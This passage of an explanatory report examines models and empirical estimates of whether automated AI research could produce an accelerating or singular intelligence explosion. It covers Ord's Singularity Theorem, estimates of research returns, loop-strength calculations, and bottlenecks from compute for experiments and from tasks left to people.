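Growth could follow the *A* log *A* form if the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A* and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it is plausible but fragile, because growth would leave the narrow band between exponential and singular if ideas became even slightly harder to find or researchers duplicated even a little of one another's work.

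A singular loop isn't necessarily faster in practice. If another loop's doublings last six months, three months, two months, a month and a half and so on, their total length is infinite, yet that loop makes a thousandfold improvement in about 18 months. The singular loop with *p* = 1.2 and the same first doubling takes 35 months, and it overtakes the other loop only in the last moments before month 46. By then, software in the other loop would have doubled more than a thousand times, far more than a fixed stock of chips could physically allow.

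### Loops that run in rounds

Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, so a gain made this second speeds up research in the next. Real feedback comes in rounds, because a laboratory has to design, train and put to work a new model before that model can help with its successor. Ord compares these rounds to the feedback from a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again.

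If every round takes the same time, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system that starts at 2 and adds the square of its current level each round goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. If the system instead grew continuously, at a rate per round equal to the square of its level, it would reach infinity halfway through the first round.

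This is why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. If each of those rounds takes six months, capability doubles about every four months during the first round and every 17 days during the fourth. The doubling time shrinks toward zero, so growth is faster than exponential. But the generation time is still six months, so capability never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that, when rounds vary in length, growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold. He calls this the Singularity Theorem. The first condition, which he calls the Zeno condition, is that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The second, the boundlessness condition, is that the gains add up to an unlimited total.

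Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the rounds shorten as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies capability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, where *A* is the level already reached. The growth is extremely fast but never singular, because the rounds add up to an infinite time. In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, which shrinks very slightly faster, and the gain in each round falls to 1/*n*. This growth is singular but slow for most of its course. If the first round took a month, the equation would reach infinity after about 101 months, but by month 90 capability would have risen by only about 225 times the gain of the first month. The theorem classifies growth by how it ends, so we can learn little from it about how much capability rises before then.

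When the loop is modeled in rounds, singular growth comes almost entirely from the rounds getting shorter. The gains don't have to grow at all, although larger and larger gains seemed to be the source of singular growth in the continuous equations. Ord therefore thinks singular growth is harder to achieve than the economists' models imply, and he regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal result of a strong loop.

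His main example of shrinking rounds is a simplified version of Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years. The gains don't need to be that large. The rounds would still add up to a finite time if computers in the *n*th generation were *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as those in the first, but not if they were only *n* times as fast.

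Solomonoff's own model was continuous and included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A fixed yearly budget then buys a growing number of artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human computer science community had, his equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid near that point. He concluded only that the artificial community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of the second case. His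 loop also depends on buying new machines, so it doesn't show what software could do on a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson describe a software version of the loop, in which better algorithms make each training run shorter than the last. If each run takes the same fraction of the previous run's time, any number of runs fits into a finite period. But part of each efficiency gain has to go into shortening the next run, which leaves less for building a better model. The loop keeps speeding up only if *r* stays above 1 even after that part is set aside.

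### When the rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI agent might take seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, but repeatedly rewriting the scaffold of an unchanged model would probably soon stop helping. Better methods of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, take months to develop. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. AI might shorten each of these times by a large factor, but they could still reach a minimum.

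An invented example shows how much a minimum round length matters. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes six months, and every later round takes 80% of the time of the one before. With no minimum, the rounds add up to 30 months, when capability becomes infinite. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first nine rounds still take the same time, 26 months in total, and every later round takes a month, so capability then doubles six times as often as at the start. At month 30, it is about 8,000 times its starting level instead of infinite.

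A minimum generation time therefore stops the loop from speeding up further, but progress can remain rapid. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth settles into a faster exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round only adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear.

Ord divides the path he considers plausible into four phases. In phase 0, people do the research and progress is exponential. In phase 1, AI replaces human labour and the rounds get shorter. Progress is faster than exponential only in this phase, and the speed-up slows as the rounds approach their minimum length. In phase 2, progress is exponential again, but at a faster rate, and in phase 3 it levels off.

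Models with a *p* above 1 could still be useful for phase 1, but only up to the point where the rounds stop shrinking. How much capability AI gains in phase 2 depends on the minimum generation time and the distance to the ceiling, neither of which the equations supply.

### How high is the ceiling?

A standard way to model growth with an upper limit is to subtract a term that is tiny at first and large later. For exponential growth, this gives the logistic equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*<sup>2</sup>/*K*, in which growth stops when *A* reaches *K*. Ord notes that the same can be done with a faster-than-exponential equation. The models based on Jones's equation leave this term out, so diminishing returns alone never stop their growth.

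Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game if its opponent had too large an advantage, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Limited matter and energy would set a lower ceiling, and the best possible silicon chip or neural network might fall far below what those resources allow. Training data could impose another limit, because it contains little about skills that people can't put into words. An explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Different explosions might therefore end at very different levels, and it is a mistake to assume that one would always end close to perfect reasoning.

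Eth and Davidson point out that software on a fixed stock of chips must have a ceiling, because only a finite number of different programs can run on those chips and one of them must be the best. Once research found it, *r* would be zero, because more research could bring no further gain. If *r* starts above 1, it must pass through 1 on the way down. Progress would stop accelerating there but would continue at a slowing pace.

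They see no good reason for this ceiling to lie just above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans were only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and probably not the most intelligent that could exist. They also compare how much computation people and AI models use to learn. A common estimate is that the brain performs around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or about 10<sup>24</sup> over 30 years of learning. In early 2025, developers were using close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the largest models. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, AI training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn, so it is better evidence that there is room for improvement than of how much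 there is.

### More researchers or better ones?

A model in which *A* is efficiency describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in how clever each one is, so Ord says it models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. But the bound applies only once AI can do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, where people still perform some tasks, efficiency gains alone aren't enough for a runaway.

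Eth and Davidson include intelligence in their measure of software progress. They count a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. This lets a single number cover both kinds of progress, but it assumes that a better researcher is worth some definite number of ordinary ones. That assumption fails for a problem that no number of ordinary researchers could solve. Ord concludes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

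Efficiency can also take off while capability doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues show that this happens if better algorithms bring smaller and smaller gains in capability, for example because capability is close to its upper limit. Ord describes one way this might happen. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Even unlimited compute might not make such models excel at tasks where there is no clear way to score the answers.

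What counts as an explosion depends partly on the choice of measure. Changing the scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential, as the chess ratings showed. It has much less effect on whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at some date, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some quantities can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A machine that fails once in 100 attempts averages 100 attempts between failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 averages 1,000. If it then stops failing altogether, the average becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

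Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this average. A model with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of any length with perfect reliability, provided they were of the kind METR tests. But it might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another model might solve much harder problems with far less compute. A longer time horizon also would not necessarily shorten the rounds of the loop, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how quickly the model completes them.

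## How strong is the loop on present evidence?

No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers have to estimate the returns to research, *r*, from years in which people did nearly all the work. Most of their central estimates are between about 0.8 and 1.9, and most of the ranges around those estimates include the threshold of 1. One group has tried to calculate how strong the loop is today and concluded that it probably isn't sustaining itself yet, but a different value for one poorly known input can reverse that result.

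### Reading *r* off past progress

The usual method divides the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which gives *r* if both grow steadily. Both rates are hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the ways of fitting Jones's equation to data and warned that the difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. Their estimate of *r* for computer chess, which Tadepalli lists alongside later estimates, is 0.83. The loop would fade if AI research had the same *r*.

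Eth and Davidson estimated the ratio of the speed of software progress to the growth of research inputs in several areas of AI, and got values between 1 and 4. They concluded that software improvements could plausibly make progress faster and faster even if the supply of hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later ran simulations for Forethought using a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision.

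Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, which gives more weight to productive researchers than a headcount does.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
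|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models matter most here, and theirs is the only estimate with both a central value and a range entirely above 1. It is also easy to dispute, because papers on language don't include all the research that improved language models. For example, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's models, relies on "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work on computer vision.

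Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute takes up roughly two thirds of a laboratory's research budget, so they gave its growth two thirds of the weight. By this measure, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year, while training efficiency improved about threefold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an *r* of about 0.96, half the figure from the paper counts.

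This measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise *r*, possibly by a lot. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If that were the right measure of effort, the same threefold gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of about 5. But much academic work never helps a frontier model, and a method that works in a small academic experiment may fail at a large laboratory's scale. The right figure lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

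The output side has problems too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant, although they suspect that progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, identify errors in both directions. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining and omit later training and better tools, which would make *r* too low. But laboratories were also buying far more compute throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on those purchases. That would make *r* too high for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

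### How fast would a fully automated laboratory accelerate?

Chan and colleagues applied Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to a laboratory in which AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

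The same equation reaches infinity at about month 19, two months later, so it can't describe the end of this period well. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that the speed less than doubles. If *r* stays the same but λ is lower, progress takes longer to reach the tenfold pace, about 23 months with λ at 1 and 44 months with λ at 0.5, instead of 17. To reach that pace, the software must become about 360 times better in the original calculation, nearly 4,000 times better with λ at 1, and about 15 million times better with λ at 0.5. Software could easily reach a ceiling before a 15-million-fold improvement.

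The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over from the staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that the new workforce might be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 20 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than present ones.

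Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. According to Jones's equation, if that workforce became a thousand times larger and λ were 1.40, research would become about 16,000 times faster overnight. Ho and Whitfill warn against using the equation this way. It was designed for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, though even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

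Experiments also need chips. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter using a standard economic formula in which more labour can make up for a lack of compute, but with diminishing returns. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises total effort by only about 26%. Every estimate of *r* must then be divided by three, which lowers the central value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the value for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models would be only 1.07. With this adjustment, almost all of the favourable evidence would instead be evidence for a loop that fades, so the strength of the loop depends heavily on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments.

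Davidson and Houlden's simulations do include a fixed supply of compute for experiments alongside a growing AI workforce. They assume that the number of AI researchers is proportional to the level of software, and that software and compute each account for half of recent AI progress. They produce the chances given earlier, about 60% for three years of AI progress in one year and about 20% for ten years of progress in one year. Software would have to deliver all of this progress without new chips. If software efficiency normally triples every year, three years of total progress requires a gain of about 730-fold, and ten years requires about 3.5 billion-fold. The probabilities are also uncertain because they depend on *r*, whose range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes loops that fade quickly and loops that take off.

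### Does the loop sustain itself today?

Cunningham and colleagues address the present, when AI raises the output of human researchers but hasn't replaced them. They multiply three quantities, and the loop accelerates if the product is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The return to research plays the same role as *r*. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and rough figures suggest that the number of staff at the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have too.

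To estimate how much better algorithms raise capability, they compared models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since either change lets a laboratory do twice as much effective training.

The remaining quantity is how much a one-point gain in ECI raises research effort. Given the other two values, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort, which is just enough when the return is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that rate, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

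No one has measured this quantity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold increase in research effort over those 16 points.

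Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their uplift, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. If labour accounted for a third of effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, a fourfold uplift would add only about 3% per point. The 9% estimate also combines a survey that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview with a 16-point distance to a different model.

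Other uncertainties could push the result above the threshold. The table shows the strength of the loop (the product of the three quantities) for several values of the return to research, with the slope held at 6.5.

| Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Strength with a twofold uplift | Strength with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.3 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
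| 1.6 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 0.54 | 1.07 |

With a fourfold uplift, the loop passes the threshold once the return reaches about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models is slightly higher. Their number may not belong in this calculation, because they counted papers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experimental compute and inference compute in proportion to what laboratories spend on each. With a twofold uplift, none of these returns is high enough to pass the threshold.

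The return could differ from 1 for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole of model development. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the return is about 2.1, and a fourfold uplift puts the loop at about 1.2. If progress is instead 2.5-fold a year, as another study finds for pretraining at frontier scale, the loop falls to about 0.47. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they don't know how much laboratories spend on each input.

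The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gains may have come late. If all of the fourfold uplift had come with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues interpret the calculation similarly, and think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

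Another way to estimate the missing quantity, without surveys, is to combine the value of a more capable AI researcher with the share of research spending that goes on inference compute to run AI researchers. From older work on the trade-off between training and inference compute, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, one point raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by that share. With a return of 1, this implies that the loop can't sustain itself until running AI researchers takes up at least half of all research spending. If a point is worth only 15% more researchers, the loop would fall just short even at 100%. No laboratory has published its share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

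They also cite an experiment by METR that suggests spending more on AI agents to do research soon stops helping. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors estimate that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This result comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about research on the largest ones, but it fits the common observation that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle to go further.

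### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli uses the speed of recent progress to examine whether progress would accelerate if staff and chips stopped growing. He estimates the two returns that must both exceed 1 in his model, one for efficiency and one for capability.

The efficiency return covers tasks that AI can already perform. Tadepalli estimates that AI's output per unit of compute on these tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at frontier laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the minimum of two times needed to sustain the loop.

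Tadepalli's figure for the efficiency return is a weighted average of estimates from four studies. Half the weight goes to a study of the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This study is closest to what the model requires because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it, but it covers a small set of openly available AI models over a short period. On its own, it would have given an efficiency return of 1.36. The other three studies, which measure training efficiency, would individually have given 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10.

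The very low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help models of every size equally. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. Software progress might therefore slow sharply at a laboratory that stopped adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that laboratories found methods suited to ever larger models because they expected to build such models. With a fixed supply of chips, laboratories might look for different improvements.

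Capability is harder to estimate, since nobody has a complete list of research tasks or knows which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can perform every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On METR's tests, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks by fitting a curve to the times skilled people needed for METR's test tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

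With his best guesses for the inputs, the capability return is 3.45. Doubling research effort would shrink the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. Because the tasks depend on one another, the most a fixed staff could achieve with unlimited AI help would rise about 11-fold.

This return looks comfortably above 1, but the part of the curve that matters rests on 15 test tasks that took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli instead fits the curve to all tasks longer than an hour, long tasks make up more of the remaining work and the capability return falls to about 1.4. If, in addition, doing more of one task could never make up for doing less of another, the return would be about 0.5. METR chose its tasks for testing AI, and real research may contain a different mix of task lengths.

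To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each at random from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Best guess | Median of simulations | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

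The loop accelerated when both returns were above 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and its rate of progress largely determined the result. The loop accelerated in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

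Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out compute for experiments. When AI surpasses the best human researchers at a task, the model treats this only as a gain in efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which research to pursue.

The 49% also includes loops that accelerate very little. If the lower return is 1.07 and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, efficiency would have to double about 50 times, more than a quadrillionfold gain, before progress became ten times as fast. Physical limits would almost certainly stop the loop before then. If the lower return is instead 2.21, the top of the range, about six doublings would be enough. Tadepalli counts both cases as a software-driven intelligence explosion because his definition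 requires only that growth keeps accelerating, but only the second could compress years of progress into months.

### Why the answers differ

An *r* of 1.9 and a loop strength of 0.56 can both be right, because they describe different stages of automation. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency at present raises research effort by about 48% if the uplift over the 16 points was fourfold, and by about 22% if it was twofold. After full automation, the same doubling would allow a laboratory to run twice as many AI researchers, which would double research effort if labour were all that research needed. The last two quantities in Cunningham and colleagues' product would then multiply to 1, so the strength of the loop would equal the return to research. Even if research became no easier, automation could therefore bring a fading loop to the threshold or past it.

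Tadepalli's estimate concerns a point between these stages and a more distant future. In his model, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so his 49% is about whether acceleration would eventually follow, not whether it has begun.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the estimates treat compute. Chan and colleagues leave it out for simplicity. Tadepalli includes a fixed supply of compute for running AI researchers but leaves out compute for their experiments, while Davidson and Houlden include both. In Ho and Whitfill's adjusted version, where experiments account for two thirds of research effort, a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need a return above 3 for its progress to accelerate, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

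## What could hold the loop back?

Compute for experiments is one of several inputs that a software loop needs but can't produce itself. The loop may also need work that only people can do, months for each training run, and data about the world. Any of these can become a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it limits progress even if the others are plentiful.

Some bottlenecks only slow the loop. The loop with a growth exponent of 1.2 in the earlier table reaches infinity after 46 months. If a bottleneck made every doubling take twice as long, the loop would get there after 92 months, and each doubling would still be shorter than the one before. Other bottlenecks stop the acceleration by weakening the link between better AI and more research. If extra AI researchers add almost nothing while research keeps getting harder, each doubling takes longer than the last.

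### Can more researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

AI research needs researchers to design and interpret experiments, and compute to run them. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. AI researchers might save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning the same thing from smaller ones. But if every promising idea has to pass a test that uses a lot of compute, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to run their tests.

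The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. The table shows how total research effort changes in an imaginary laboratory as its AI workforce grows but its chips stay the same. Labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| AI labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

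Adding labour can raise effort without limit if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, extra labour does not raise effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace its researchers. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort, which gives the earlier threshold of 3 when that share is a third. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if research gets easier as it advances. If it did, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

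They then estimated σ from the staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company minimising its research costs shifts towards whichever input is getting cheaper, and shifts further if one can easily replace the other. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

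Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite results. When they measured compute in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

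The same history can support both results. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, and companies used much more of it per employee, so they seem to have substituted computation for labour. But AI models grew so fast that one experiment near the scale of the largest models became more expensive relative to pay. Labour's share of spending fell even though labour had become cheaper relative to those experiments, which suggests that companies couldn't replace the experiments with labour.

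Neither estimate is secure. The first has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate described research correctly. It also falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but that difference could determine whether the loop runs away.

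The second estimate depends on a rough assumption that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But according to an Epoch AI analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Because the assumed ratio is fixed, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in Whitfill and Wu's data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the size of the error changed over time.

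Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck just by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, an experiment can do ten times as much with the same chips, but so can the full training run whose results it is meant to predict. A laboratory whose chips allowed three frontier-scale experiments a year can still run only three.

Laboratories can get around this by extrapolating from small experiments. If AI researchers learned to predict the results of a full run from tests a ten-thousandth of its size instead of a thousandth, the same chips could run ten times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu keep this ratio fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and could plausibly get better at it, though small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models. AI researchers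 might also turn to approaches that need less compute, or make some progress without experiments.

Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on research effort could be high. At a σ of 0.89, a laboratory where the two initially matter equally could raise its research effort up to about 300-fold on the same chips. If compute accounts for two thirds of the effort, the limit is a little under 30-fold. A shortage of experimental compute could therefore stop the acceleration almost immediately, stop it after a large burst of progress, or only slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could find out which by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

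### Algorithms that need larger models

A fixed stock of chips might also limit which algorithms are useful. Most of the gains in training efficiency that Hans Gundlach and colleagues could account for depended on growing compute. Their figures imply that overall efficiency more than doubled each year on average from 2012 to 2023, while the part that didn't depend on scale improved by only about 9% a year. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones when compute is low, according to Chan and colleagues.

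Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this could blunt the loop. Instead of simply multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute, they set capability at

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* stays at 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could go on finding better algorithms, but those algorithms would be useless until the laboratory had more chips. If *T* then rose to 1,000 as well, capability would jump to a million.

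The best reply, given earlier, is that companies may have found such algorithms only because they expected to build larger models. Compute at the leading companies has kept growing, so we can't tell from their record how much they would find if they tried to get more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A loop would also start with today's stock of chips and could use any algorithm that needed no more. But if the returns to research are already close to 1, even a modest dependence on scale could stop the acceleration.

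### The tasks that people still have to do

When a project needs several kinds of work, the slowest part limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI can do 18 days' worth of a 20-day research project, and does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 3.8 days. At a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over two days, because people need two days for the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Economists describe a similar effect, in which the output of complementary tasks depends mainly on the weakest one.

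As in Tadepalli's model, the acceleration eventually stops if the human share of the work stays fixed, but it may continue if that share keeps shrinking. If AI later learns to do three quarters of the work still left to people, their part falls from two days to half a day, and the maximum speedup rises from 10-fold to 40-fold.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, that in a wider system including hardware and the rest of the economy, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. This is a sufficient condition for explosive growth, but as Chan and colleagues note, we lack data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate and how much they will limit progress.

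Weak loops can also strengthen one another in the wider system. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8%, and hardware has the same effect on hardware research. Because 0.8% is less than 1%, each loop would fade on its own. But suppose a 1% improvement in either also speeds up research on the other by 0.25%, because better chips run more AI researchers and better AI designs better chips. If both improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.05%, so the two loops together accelerate.

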